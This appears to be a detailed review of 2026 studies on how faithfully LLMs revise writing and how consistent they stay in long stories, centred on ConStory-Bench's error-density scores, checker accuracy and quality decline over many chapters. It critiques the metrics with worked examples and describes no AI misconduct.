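In one case DeepSeek rated the change from "often" to "always" as minor and approved the passage. The checklist worked well on these passages, but Kaliutau did not test whether it also makes judges reject sound paraphrases.

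An automatic score can rise when a revision states the author's claims more weakly. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models revise paragraphs from computer science papers, either by polishing them or by addressing a reviewer's likely concerns. Two AI reviewers gave higher scores to the revisions that addressed concerns, by 0.69 to 1.29 points out of 10 depending on the model that wrote them. Removing only the added qualifications lowered the overall score by 0.82 points on average. Four human readers found GPT-6 Astra's qualified versions harder to read than its polished ones, and thought the authors sounded less certain.

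### Why the two studies disagree

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* concludes that models substantially change an author's meaning, while Huber and Niklaus conclude that they do not. The choice of texts cannot explain much of this disagreement, since both studies use first drafts of the same 86 essays. The studies differ more in their models. Llama-3.1-Nemotron is from 2024, and the three models in the newer study are smaller commercial ones from 2025. Stronger models have since replaced all four.

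The instructions probably matter at least as much. Huber and Niklaus asked models only to improve an argument, while the other study also asked them to expand essays or to act on an expert's criticism. Liao and colleagues tested the effect of the instructions directly, using 77 paragraphs published before ChatGPT. A model listed the claims in each paragraph and recorded whether each revision kept, strengthened, weakened, limited, retracted or dropped each one.

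Six models weakened or limited between 3 and 11 per cent of the claims when they only polished the text. When the prompt asked for a paragraph that would hold up under peer review, GPT-6 Astra weakened or limited 38 per cent of claims and retracted 7.9 per cent, while Claude Opus 5.5 weakened or limited 12 per cent and retracted 0.4 per cent. GPT-6 Astra retracted claims about as often when the prompt asked for scientific accuracy without mentioning review.

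The studies also measure different things. A shift in an embedding can come from style alone, and a careful reading of ten texts can miss a lost qualification. Different measures also explain the apparent disagreement about tone. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* counted emotional words and found more positive and more negative ones after revision. Huber and Niklaus measured the balance between positive and negative and found that most texts moved towards neutral or changed little. Both findings can be true, because increases in positive and negative words offset each other in the balance.

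Tracking each claim, as Liao and colleagues did, comes closer to testing faithfulness, but someone has to decide when a claim has changed. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), annotators agreed that changes of meaning were uncommon but disagreed about which claims had changed.

Changing a claim may also improve it. Two PhD students compared a sample of GPT-6 Astra's revisions with the full papers, and both thought the model had changed 48 claims. They agreed that 28 of these changes were justified, often because the authors had overstated their results, and that 10 were unnecessary. An author who wanted a correct paper might welcome the 28 justified changes, but a test of whether the model kept to the author's argument would count them as departures.

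## Where contradictions appear in stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words

A model that writes thousands of words can contradict what it stated earlier. *Lost in Stories* (Li and colleagues, March 2026) introduces ConStory-Bench, a benchmark that counts these contradictions in long stories and records where they occur. A different team wrote *Narrative Flattening*.

### The prompts and the errors

The team collected stories from seven public datasets and used OpenAI's o4-mini to rewrite each one as a request for a story of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Removing near-duplicates and trivial cases left 2,000 prompts for four tasks.

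| Task | Prompts | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 751 | Write freely from a minimal plot idea |
| Continuation | 432 | Extend an opening fragment into a full story |
| Expansion | 422 | Develop a short outline |
| Completion | 395 | Write the middle between a given beginning and ending |

The continuation prompts may not contain any story text for the model to continue. The one that the team prints is for a story about two online friends who trick a teammate in a shooting game. It includes the instruction to "start with the tense Urban Terror match" but not the text of that opening. If the others are similar, the task tests whether a model contradicts itself more than whether it contradicts an author's text.

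Li and colleagues sort errors into five categories with 19 subtypes. The examples below are invented.

| Category | Subtypes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline and plot | Conflicting dates, conflicting durations, presence in two places at once, effects without causes, broken causal logic, abandoned plot elements | The crossing takes twelve minutes in one chapter and forty in the next |
| Characterisation | False or lost memories, knowledge a character could not have, fluctuating skills, forgotten abilities | Joan tells the consultant they have never met, although they have |
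| World and setting | Broken rules of the world, broken social norms, shifting geography | The hospital moves to the near bank |
| Facts and details | Changed appearance, confused names, mismatched numbers | Ruth Pell becomes Ruth Bell |
| Narration and style | Shifts in perspective, tone or style | The narrator changes from "she" to "I" |

Some of these, such as an abandoned subplot or a change of tone, are not contradictions in the strict sense, because they do not involve two statements that cannot both be true.

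### How the checker works

The team's checker uses o4-mini with a separate prompt for each category. It extracts passages that seem likely to conflict, compares them in pairs, and labels each pair consistent or contradictory. For each contradiction, it quotes both passages, records their positions, names the subtype and explains its reasoning.

The quotations let a person check each verdict, and some that Li and colleagues print are doubtful. One story clearly contradicts itself, because a character called Dorian has blue eyes in paragraph 6 and emerald eyes in paragraph 17. In another, a hitchhiker has been on the road "since I was twenty-one, a full decade before the millennium turned", and later gives the time as "about six years". The checker takes the first statement to mean ten years of travelling, but it more naturally means that the travelling began around 1990, so both statements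 are true if the story takes place in 1996. In a third, the narrator lives beneath a ruined opera house, and a later passage describes a night when it was full of life, which could be a memory from before it fell into ruin.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't distinguish mistakes from contradictions that serve a purpose, such as a surprise ending.

### Two ways to score a story

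Longer stories offer more chances for error, so the main score is the consistency error density (CED), the number of errors per 10,000 words:

CED = e / (w / 10,000)

Here e is the number of errors the checker reports and w is the number of words. A model's score is the average over its stories, and lower is better.

CED can't distinguish an error-free story of 8,000 words from one of 800, since both score 0. The team therefore adds a second score that rewards length:

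Q = w / (1 + e)

For each prompt, the team ranks all the models' stories by Q, from highest to lowest. A model's group relative rank (GRR) is its average position, so lower is again better.

| Invented story | Words | Errors | CED | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8,000 | 1 | 1.25 | 4,000 |
| B | 3,000 | 0 | 0 | 3,000 |
| C | 800 | 0 | 0 | 800 |

CED puts story A last and Q puts it first. Under Q, a story with one error scores higher than any error-free story less than half its length. Q equals the word count when a story has no reported errors, which is the usual case for the best models. GPT-5 averaged 0.09 errors per story, so at least 91 per cent of its stories had none. The rank therefore mostly reflects how much a model writes.

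A model that writes much less than the prompt requested can seem more consistent than it is when judged by CED alone, so *ConWriter* recommends reading CED together with length.

According to Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, the released code counts how many error subtypes appear in a story, not how many errors. If a character's eyes change colour five times, that adds one to the count, which cannot exceed 19.

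The second complication is that CED averages the error densities of individual stories, which gives short stories great influence. One error in a 500-word story gives a CED of 20. In an example with five invented stories, Li and colleagues divide the total errors by the total words and get 1.83. Their formula, which averages the five densities, gives 1.43. The published scores seem to follow the formula, and the choice of method can change the order of models, as the next table shows.

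### Scores for models from 2024 and 2025

The table gives results for eight of the systems. LongWriter-Zero is a model trained to write long texts, and DOME plans a story and stores facts about it as it writes.

| System | CED | GRR | Average words | Errors per story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.113 | 3.05 | 9,050 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.305 | 7.79 | 5,584 | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 | 4.90 | 8,929 | 0.37 |
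| GLM-4.6 | 0.528 | 8.45 | 4,949 | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.541 | 10.89 | 3,724 | 0.15 |
| LongWriter-Zero | 0.669 | 5.45 | 13,393 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 17.59 | 1,241 | 0.09 |
| DOME | 1.033 | 6.94 | 8,399 | 0.84 |

GPT-5 is best on both scores. The Gemini figure is slightly uncertain, because a separate breakdown by task gives 0.302 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.305 for the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash.

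DOME ranks better than Gemini despite having more than three times the error density, because DOME's stories are longer. GPT-4o made as few errors per story as GPT-5, but its stories were about a seventh as long. Dividing total errors by total words gives about 0.41 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.40 for LongWriter-Zero, so the clear gap between them in the table depends on how the errors are averaged.

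Few models wrote stories of the requested length. About two-thirds of GPT-5's and Claude's stories exceeded 8,000 words, but only 2.1 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 0.2 per cent of DeepSeek's did. For most models, the results come from stories of 1,000 to 6,000 words.

Facts and details were the largest category of error for the three leading models, followed by timeline and plot. Claude made 0.224 errors per 10,000 words in facts and details and 0.128 in the timeline.

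### Continuation and free generation

Continuation prompts led to fewer reported errors than generation prompts in 30 of the 33 systems whose results the team broke down by task.

| CED by task | Generation | Continuation | Expansion | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.110 | 0.093 | 0.070 | 0.188 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.379 | 0.233 | 0.277 | 0.257 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.670 | 0.387 | 0.498 | 0.402 |
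| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.795 | 0.325 | 0.382 | 0.465 |

Li and colleagues conclude that generation, which means writing without any prior context, is the hardest task for consistency. Of the four tasks, it had the highest density of contradictions for 21 of the 33 systems, but GPT-5 did worst on completion.

A later study, *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), found the opposite order. It tested NarraWorld, a system that stores facts, characters' beliefs and open plot lines for a model to consult as it writes. GPT-5 wrote 200 stories from ConStory-Bench prompts in instalments, with NarraWorld, one of five other memory systems, or no memory system. In all eight set-ups, it made more errors per 10,000 words when continuing an opening fragment than in free generation. When GPT-5 could see everything written so far, the rates were 0.255 for continuation and 0.136 for free generation.

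One possible reason is that an opening fragment contains facts the model did not generate and must not contradict. But the continuations also came in five long instalments and the generated stories in eight shorter ones, so the difference may come from the procedure, and the two studies do not show that continuing a text is easier than starting one.

### Uncertainty at the errors

Li and colleagues also asked whether a model is less certain of its next word where it makes an error. They measured this with entropy, which is low when a model strongly favours one next token and high when it spreads its probability over many:

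H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th candidate. Four candidates with a probability of 0.25 each give an entropy of 2 bits. If one has 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits.

The team averaged entropy over the passages with errors and over the whole text for two open models.

| Measure | Qwen3-30B, whole text | Qwen3-30B, errors | Qwen3-4B, whole text | Qwen3-4B, errors |
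|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (bits) | 1.144 | 1.281 | 1.073 | 1.280 |
| Probability of the chosen token | 0.690 | 0.652 | 0.710 | 0.653 |
| Perplexity | 1.888 | 1.935 | 1.857 | 1.960 |

Entropy is 12 per cent higher at errors for the larger model and 19 per cent higher for the smaller one. Perplexity is only 2.5 and 5.6 per cent higher, respectively, so it is a weak sign of errors even when measured only on the faulty passages.

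The team argues that a rise in entropy could serve as an early warning, prompting a system to check itself. The averages don't establish this, because passages with contradictions tend to contain names, numbers and dates, which are hard to predict even when they are right. The comparison with the whole text does not control for that difficulty. A fairer baseline would be correct sentences that also state a name or number.

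Errors are also rare, so even a good signal would raise many false alarms. Suppose a story has 500 sentences and two contain contradictions. If high entropy flags 80 per cent of the faulty sentences and 20 per cent of the sound ones, it flags about 101 sentences, fewer than two of them faulty. A second check that takes little compute might still make this worthwhile, but the study doesn't test one.

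### A steady rate of error

The number of errors grew roughly in proportion to length, with a correlation of 0.973 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and 0.478 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Growth of this kind means the error rate is steady. If a model averages 0.2 errors in stories of 4,000 words and 0.4 in stories of 8,000, its CED is 0.5 at both lengths. If the longer stories averaged 0.8 errors, their CED would be 1.0, which would be evidence that the model is less consistent in longer stories.

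A steady rate of contradictions is also better than a simple model would predict. A story with 100 stated facts has 4,950 pairs that could conflict, and one with 200 has 19,900. If every pair were equally likely to conflict, doubling the length would roughly quadruple the contradictions.

The evidence for a steady rate is limited, however. The long and short stories were written for different prompts, and a model may write longer stories when the plot is simple. A correlation measures how closely the points follow a line, not how steep the line is. The checker may also miss more errors in longer stories, which would make an accelerating rate look steady. Wan and Chen found that reported errors level off in much longer stories, probably because the judge cannot list them all.

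Errors of fact and detail correlate with errors of characterisation (0.304), setting (0.255) and timeline (0.176). Li and colleagues suggest a shared cause, but correlations this weak could arise largely because longer stories have more errors of most kinds.

### Do errors cluster in the middle?

Li and colleagues write in the abstract of their July 2026 version that errors tend to appear around the middle of stories. In the text and on the project's web page, they place most contradictions between 40 and 60 per cent of the way through. The table gives the averages behind this claim as percentages of story length. The last two columns are calculated from the first three.

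| Subtype | "Fact" | "Contradiction" | Average gap | Difference between the first two columns | Later passage, whichever it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting dates | 22.6 | 48.9 | 29.7 | 26.3 | 50.6 |
| Broken rules of the world | 23.7 | 39.4 | 23.4 | 15.7 | 43.3 |
| Mismatched numbers | 23.4 | 40.6 | 23.8 | 17.2 | 43.9 |
| Shifting geography | 20.4 | 39.2 | 31.0 | 18.8 | 45.3 |
| Confused names | 21.6 | 34.4 | 23.3 | 12.8 | 39.7 |
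| False or lost memories | 21.8 | 38.2 | 25.4 | 16.4 | 42.7 |
| Shifts in perspective | 13.7 | 12.2 | 4.7 | −1.5 | 15.3 |

Only two of the seven averages for contradictions lie between 40 and 60 per cent, while five lie between 34 and 41.

Li and colleagues treat the earlier passage as the fact and the later one as the contradiction. If the labels always followed this order, the average gap between the two passages would equal the difference between their average positions. The average gap is larger in every row, so some passages labelled as contradictions must come before the facts they contradict.

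Suppose one error has its fact 10 per cent of the way through a story and its contradiction at 40 per cent, and another has its fact at 50 per cent and its contradiction at 20. The facts and the contradictions both have an average position of 30 per cent, so the difference between the averages is 0, but the average gap between a fact and its contradiction is 30 percentage points.

If the reversed pairs are as far apart as the others, about 23 per cent of the confused names and about 6 per cent of the conflicting dates are in reverse order. This is probably because the checker's instructions require a contradictory sentence and a conflicting statement from elsewhere, but don't specify which must come earlier. In one example in the instructions, the "fact" is in chapter 5 and the "contradiction" in chapter 2.

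If all three columns cover the same errors, the average position of the later passage in each pair is (fact + contradiction + gap) / 2. This gives 40 to 51 per cent for six of the seven subtypes, which agrees much better with the team's description.

An average position near the middle does not show that contradictions cluster there, since errors at 10 and 90 per cent of the way through a story also average 50 per cent. A steady error rate would produce the same average, because if a model is equally likely to contradict itself on any page, the later passage in each contradiction will fall, on average, halfway through the story.

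Another useful comparison is two points chosen at random in a text. The later one falls before position t only if both do, which has probability t². Its average position is therefore

∫₀¹ (1 − t²) dt = 2/3

and by symmetry the earlier one averages 1/3. Contradictions would follow this pattern if any two passages were equally likely to conflict. The observed later passages come well before two-thirds, and the earlier ones, at 14 to 21 per cent after the same correction, come well before one-third.

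The data therefore give no sign of a weak spot in the middle or a breakdown towards the end. They suggest that contradictions usually involve something stated in the first fifth of the story, where writers tend to introduce people, places and dates. The checker may also read openings more carefully than later pages. In shifts in perspective, by contrast, the two conflicting passages usually come close together near the start.

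The figures for individual models are less reliable. GPT-5 had only about 180 reported errors across 1,990 stories, and its density of 0.003 for setting errors implies about five in that category. Its average positions for shifting geography and broken rules therefore mean very little.

### A thousand planted errors

To test the checker, the team had a large Qwen3 model write 200 stories containing 1,000 deliberate errors, 200 in each category, and counted how many the checker found. Two professional web novelists searched the same stories for errors at $1 per story. The table shows the novelists' average results.

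| Category | Checker's recall | Checker's precision | Writers' recall | Writers' precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline and plot | 60.0% | 81.6% | 20.3% | 46.3% |
| Characterisation | 60.5% | 96.0% | 24.2% | 89.1% |
| World and setting | 57.0% | 91.2% | 9.0% | 68.6% |
| Facts and details | 62.5% | 84.5% | 6.8% | 84.1% |
| Narration and style | 35.0% | 92.1% | 9.0% | 58.6% |
| All | 55.0% | 88.4% | 13.9% | 66.0% |

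Li and colleagues report the writers' overall recall as 17.1 per cent in their text but 13.9 per cent in their table. By either figure, the checker found more than three times as many errors as the writers, and the team concludes that it substantially outperforms human experts.

The comparison is unfair to the writers, who finished all 200 stories within two days. On eight-hour days, that leaves less than five minutes per story, including the time to copy out the two conflicting passages and explain each error. A person reading 250 words a minute covers about 1,200 words in that time. Unless the stories were very short, the writers must have skimmed, and the pay gave them little reason to read more carefully. The result shows what hurried readers miss, so it is not a measure of what an expert can find.

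The checker's high precision may not carry over to ordinary stories either. It raised 72 flags that matched no planted error, or 0.36 per story, compared with only 0.09 per story on GPT-5's work. False alarms that occur equally often in any story therefore cannot explain all 72. Some may be real errors that nobody planted, and others may be side effects of the planted ones.

### How low recall affects the scores

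A checker that finds 55 per cent of errors reports too few. If precision and recall were the same for every model, the true density would be

true CED = reported CED × precision / recall

The correction factor is 0.884 / 0.550, or about 1.6. Applying it would raise GPT-5's score from 0.113 to 0.18, Gemini's from 0.305 to 0.49 and Claude's from 0.520 to 0.84. The order of the models would stay the same.

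The checker's recall probably differs between models, though. It found 62.5 per cent of planted factual errors but only 35 per cent of planted style errors. If one model made ten factual errors and another made ten style errors, the checker would report about six for the first and three or four for the second.

Subtle errors could distort the scores more. Suppose the checker finds 70 per cent of obvious errors and 20 per cent of subtle ones. It would report 6 errors for a weak model that made eight obvious errors and two subtle ones, and 1 for a strong model that made five subtle ones. The strong model makes half as many errors but appears to make a sixth as many. Very low scores may therefore partly reflect errors that are harder to find.

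### Readers who took more time

*Shared Worlds, Private Minds* includes a more careful human check, with a newer judge. The researchers took 12 prompts, three from each task. GPT-5 had written three stories for each prompt, one using NarraWorld, one using a rival memory system called Graphiti, and one using the full text so far. Two readers with backgrounds in narrative analysis independently marked which of the 19 subtypes each of the 36 stories contained. A coordinator who did not know which system had been used settled disagreements.

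Two readers checked 36 stories for 19 subtypes of error, making 684 decisions each. Both found an error in 7 cases, neither did in 666, and only one did in 11. They agreed 98.4 per cent of the time, but kappa was only 0.55 because both almost always answered "no error", so they would have agreed about 96 per cent of the time by chance.

The final count was five errors. The automatic judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, flagged eight, including four of those five, so its precision was 50 per cent and its recall 80 per cent.

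| Writing with | Errors confirmed by people | Errors flagged by the judge | Flags that people confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NarraWorld | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Graphiti | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Full text so far | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The coordinator was supposed to settle only disagreements, yet the final count of five is lower than the seven errors that both readers had marked, so at least two of those must have dropped out. Restoring them could raise the judge's precision. Recall is also measured only against the errors people confirmed, and both the people and the judge may have missed others.

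The percentages are very rough because there were so few errors, but they suggest a correction in the opposite direction from the planted-error test. In that test, the checker reported too few errors, and correcting for this raised GPT-5's score from 0.113 to about 0.18. Here, the judge reported eight errors and people confirmed five, a ratio that would lower the score to about 0.07. Neither correction is exact because the judges differ. False alarms matter more when real errors are rare, so scores for the strongest models are probably the least reliable.

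### Newer models and other judges

Wan and Chen ran newer models on 100 of the generation prompts, asking for 10,000 words in a single answer. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, GPT-5.6 Luna had a CED of 5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 6.2. GPT-5 had scored 0.11 on the generation prompts, but it is very unlikely that GPT-5.6 Luna contradicts itself about fifty times as often.

The choice of judge cannot explain the whole gap. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also judged the stories in *Shared Worlds, Private Minds*, where GPT-5 scored 0.200 when it could see the full text. Wan and Chen had changed the judge's instructions to report only errors in marked chapters. In a test on 20 stories, marking every chapter instead of none nearly tripled the number of reported errors, with about the same precision, and raised the share of confirmed errors that the judge found from about 38 to 91 per cent. Small changes in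 wording can therefore affect the score more than a change of model does.

The researchers also planted pairs of contradictory statements in stories of about 10,000 words. The judge reported 29 of 30 in the right category, compared with 55 per cent in the original test, but these contradictions were explicit and conspicuous. Across all the lengths they tested, a single planted contradiction led to reports under about four subtypes on average, so the code that counts each subtype once can still count one mistake several times. The judge also reported an error, usually a shift in style, for 79 per cent of the harmless statements that the researchers inserted as a control.

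Other studies use different judges and samples. *MUSE* (2026) scores 38 of the prompts with Claude Sonnet 4.6, while *ConWriter* keeps o4-mini. CED scores are comparable only within a study, so the published results don't show whether models have become more consistent since GPT-5.

The kinds of error have changed less than the scores. In the stories that GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote in a single answer, mismatched numbers were the most common error, at about 1.6 reports per 10,000 words for each model. Conflicting durations, broken rules of the story's world and false memories came next.

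## How quality changes as texts grow to many sections and chapters

In ConStory-Bench's stories of up to about 10,000 words, contradictions seem to accumulate at a roughly steady rate. Longer texts might keep to that rate, worsen gradually, or worsen suddenly after a certain point. Four studies from 2026 follow models over more sections, chapters or steps. Two check whether each part of a text does what an instruction or plan asked of it. The other two look for contradictions with what the text has already established, so a model can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other.

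### Themes assigned to sections

He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, asked models for texts of 5 to 500 sections, with a target of about 200 words per section. They gave randomly chosen sections each a required first letter, keyword and theme. A 500-section text had 100 such sections. The models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, included DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B.

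Most models met the constraints in texts of 5 to 50 sections. Beyond about 100 sections, the number of sections that met them stopped rising, and for Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 it was lower at 500 sections than at 200. In a 500-section text, no model met the constraints in more than 40 of the 100 sections that had them.

He and colleagues attribute the decline on themes to drift: as the story grows, models follow its flow instead of the instruction for the current section. Suppose chapter 37 of a novel about a ferry must be about a wedding, and the model continues the gearbox repair from chapter 36. The chapter fails the test, though the novel is probably more coherent than it would be with an unexplained wedding. Because the themes were random, a failure shows that the model ignored an instruction but is little evidence about coherence.

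Drift probably isn't the whole explanation either, because a section the model never wrote also counts as a failure. The table shows what some of the models produced when the team asked for 100 sections, or about 20,000 words, without these constraints. An LLM judge scored the stories' quality and was told to ignore length.

| Model | Average sections | Average words | Judge's quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
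| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 176 | 88.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3 | 1,198 | 93.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7 | 959 | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.7 | 1,854 | 84.7% |
| LongWriter-8B | 45 | 6,320 | 66.7% |

Some models stopped early with a remark such as "I hope these sections are helpful." Others skipped ahead. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, went from chapter 10 straight to chapter 40. He and colleagues suggest that models stop early because the prompt no longer fits in their context. But one of Qwen2.5-7B's texts ended after 3 of 40 sections, at 313 tokens, which is far too short to have pushed the prompt out of its context.

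The models could have written longer texts. Researchers blocked the end-of-text marker until the last section and made the next heading much more likely once a section reached its target length. With these changes, Qwen2.5-7B's average output rose from 445 to 15,651 words, and the judge's score stayed at 86.7 per cent.

In one printed example, a story set in a seaside town reads normally up to chapter 18, becomes ungrammatical in chapters 19 and 20, and turns into a long string of near-synonyms for "admired" in chapter 21.

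### Chapters compared with their plans

Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 public-domain books. Given a request, the model writes a short preview, then a plan for the whole book, and then plans and text for the chapters. The team gave it 360 requests, 240 for original fiction and 120 for fan fiction, and scored how closely each chapter followed its own plan from 1 to 7. They converted the scores to percentages, so that 4 out of 7 becomes 50 per cent.

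Scores declined unevenly, from 73.1 per cent in chapter 1 to 65.4 in chapter 2 and 50.8 in the last chapter. From chapter 2 onwards, the averages ranged from 37.2 to 65.5 per cent, so the last chapter was not the worst. Books differ in length, so the later averages probably come from fewer books and are less reliable.

The drop after chapter 1 partly reflects how the model makes its plans. It derives the plan for chapter 1 directly from the book plan and writes that chapter before planning the others. The later plans also include a breakdown into scenes, so they may require more than the first plan does. A chapter with more to include is easier to mark down, even if the model is no worse at following plans. The fall from about 65 per cent to about 50 is better evidence of a decline, because those chapters all had the same kind of plan.

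More of the original request is lost before the model writes any prose. The table shows how well each stage followed the one before it.

| Stage | Original fiction | Fan fiction |
|---|---|---|
| From request to preview | 93.7% | 86.0% |
| From preview to book plan | 54.2% | 28.1% |
| From book plan to text of chapter 1 | 39.2% | 31.1% |

The last row is low partly because one chapter can't carry out the plan of a whole book. But the book plan already departs a good deal from the preview, so a late chapter could follow its own plan closely and still not fit the book that was requested.

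A chapter can depart from its plan and still be coherent. If the plan says that Joan sells the ferry and the chapter has the council buy it, the score falls, but readers never see the plan, so they would notice only if a later chapter assumed that Joan had sold the ferry to someone else. Zierstek and colleagues did not measure contradictions between chapters. Their model beat GPT-5.5 on seven measures of writing quality and Claude Opus 4.8 on four of the seven, but those tests cover at most the first twelve paragraphs of chapter 1.

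The team trained the model on sequences of up to 262,144 tokens and also found that sufficiently long texts eventually fall into repetition and do not recover.

The two teams both examined attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier word influences the next one, but their accounts of why models stray are hard to reconcile. He and colleagues found that in a diary by Qwen2.5-3B, attention to the instructions rose at the start of each section for about 1,500 tokens, then fell almost to zero as the text became repetitive. Zierstek and colleagues found that even in later chapters, their model kept about half of its attention on material from before the current chapter, including the plans, but followed the plans less closely. Attention to a plan may therefore be necessary for following it, but it doesn't seem to be sufficient.

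### Contradictions at three lengths

*ConWriter* tests length more directly by giving models the same 20 ConStory-Bench prompts at minimum lengths of 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 words. The table shows consistency errors per 10,000 words for six of the nine models that wrote without extra help. The last two columns give approximate total errors across all 20 stories, calculated from the rates and average lengths.

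| Model | Rate at 3,000 | Rate at 6,000 | Rate at 12,000 | Errors at 3,000 | Errors at 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4-Fast | 1.39 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 9 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.07 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 10 | 16 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 3 | 6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 2 | 3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 1 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0 | 2 |

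Seven of the nine models had a lower error rate at 12,000 words than at 3,000. But there were so few stories that each model's curve depends on a handful of errors. A single error in a 3,000-word story adds about 0.17 to the average of 20 stories, which equals Qwen3.5-Plus's score at that length. GPT-5-mini's rate fell by more than half even though its error count rose from two to three.

Combining the nine models gives a firmer result. Their total errors rose from about 36 to about 68 while the stories became about three and a half times as long, so the error rate fell. These totals show no sign of a breakdown before 12,000 words. The fall in the rate may not be real, however, because the checker probably misses more errors in longer stories.

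The team's own system writes one scene at a time, records the state of the story, checks each scene against that record and repairs faulty sentences. On three models, it lowered the average rate at every length, but its advantage shrank as the stories got longer.

| Average of three models | 3,000 words | 6,000 words | 12,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing directly | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| With the system | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

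With GPT-5, the system worked reliably only at 3,000 words. In longer runs, the model sometimes ignored the contradictions reported to it, and sometimes correcting them made it fall short of the required length.

### The first contradiction in a game world

*When Stories Evolve* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces WSE-bench, a benchmark of stories that develop over up to 20 steps, as in a game. Each story starts from a fixed world, such as the court in *Hamlet*, where a player controls one character. At every step, a fixed schedule chooses one of three actions for the player, and the model writes what happens next. Twelve models each continued 42 openings under 12 arrangements of helper agents, producing 6,048 stories.

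The team scores three things separately, including coverage and consistency. Coverage is the share of the 20 planned steps that the model produced. Consistency depends on when a story first contradicts itself. A step counts as a contradiction if it conflicts with an established fact about the same thing at the same time and nothing in the story reconciles the two. For example, if a ferry sinks in step 4 and sails in step 9, the story is inconsistent unless someone raises the ferry in between.

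Many stories stop early for technical reasons, such as output in the wrong format. Counting these as consistent would flatter a model that fails often, while counting them as contradictions would blame it for text it never wrote. Chen and colleagues use a method from medical statistics, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which drops a story from the calculation once it stops:

S(t) = Π (1 − Dₖ / Yₖ), over all steps k up to t

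Consistency = (100 / 20) × Σ S(t)

Here Yₖ is the number of stories that reach step k without an earlier contradiction, and Dₖ is the number of those with a contradiction at step k. S(t) estimates the share of stories still free of contradictions after step t.

Suppose one of ten stories contradicts itself at step 3, two stop after step 4 because of technical failures, and one of the remaining seven contradicts itself at step 6. S is 0.9 after step 3 and 0.9 × 6/7, or 0.77, after step 6. If there are no more contradictions or failures, consistency is about 81. The method assumes that the stories that stopped would have contradicted themselves at the same rate as the others. If complicated stories both fail and contradict themselves more often, the score is too high.

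The timing of the first contradictions differs between the two groups of models.

| Group | In steps 1–10 | In steps 11–20 |
|---|---|---|
| Six Qwen models | 63.1% | 36.9% |
| Six frontier models, including GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.9% | 56.1% |

If the risk of contradiction were the same at every step, slightly more than half of the first contradictions would come in the first ten steps, because each story can have only one first contradiction. If instead each new step were equally likely to conflict with every earlier one, the risk would grow as the story got longer, and only about a quarter would come in those steps. The frontier models' 43.9 per cent lies between the two but closer to a steady risk. Their stories seem to become somewhat more prone to contradiction as they go on, without a sudden collapse. The Qwen figure is harder to interpret because many of those stories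 stopped early, leaving no later steps where a contradiction could occur.

The kinds of contradiction also change. Among frontier models, conflicts over relationships typically appeared around step 4 and conflicts over identity around step 7, and these mostly contradicted the description of the starting world. Conflicts over facts about the world came around step 13, when there was more of the story to contradict.

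### Why larger models mainly write more

Chen and colleagues compared five versions of Qwen2.5, from 3 to 72 billion parameters. Coverage rose by an estimated 19.3 percentage points each time model size doubled. Consistency and richness also tended to rise, but not steadily. The smallest models produced too few later steps for a reliable consistency score.

The coverage result may reflect reliability more than storytelling ability. In the more elaborate arrangements, a story ends if any of its helper agents fails. Among the Qwen models, the agent that updates the record of the world failed in 42.7 per cent of the stories that used it. A larger model may be better at returning valid output at every stage, which would make its stories longer even if the writing at each step were no better.

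The third score, richness, guards against stories that stay consistent because nothing happens:

Richness = 100 × √(Q × B)

Q depends on the number of new developments per step and reaches its maximum of 1 when there are 3.5 or more. B is the average of three ratings from 1 to 5, for the variety of events, changes in characters, and changes in the wider world, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A story with one development per step and ratings of 3, 3 and 2 has a Q of 0.46 and a B of 0.42, so its richness is about 44. A development that contradicts the story still counts towards richness.

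Among the frontier models, GPT-5.6-sol had the highest average consistency (99.0) and nearly complete coverage (97.6), while DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest richness (68.0). Giving every other character its own agent raised the frontier models' richness by 14.6 points and lowered their consistency by 2.7. The judges rated richness over whole stories, so we can't tell from these scores whether stories run out of events as they grow.

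### Where a breakdown would show

Both *ConWriter* and He and colleagues plot one result for each total length, so their curves do not show where in a text problems start. Suppose a model always stops after 60 sections, and one section in five has a constraint.

| Sections requested | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained sections | 10 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Constraints met | 10 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
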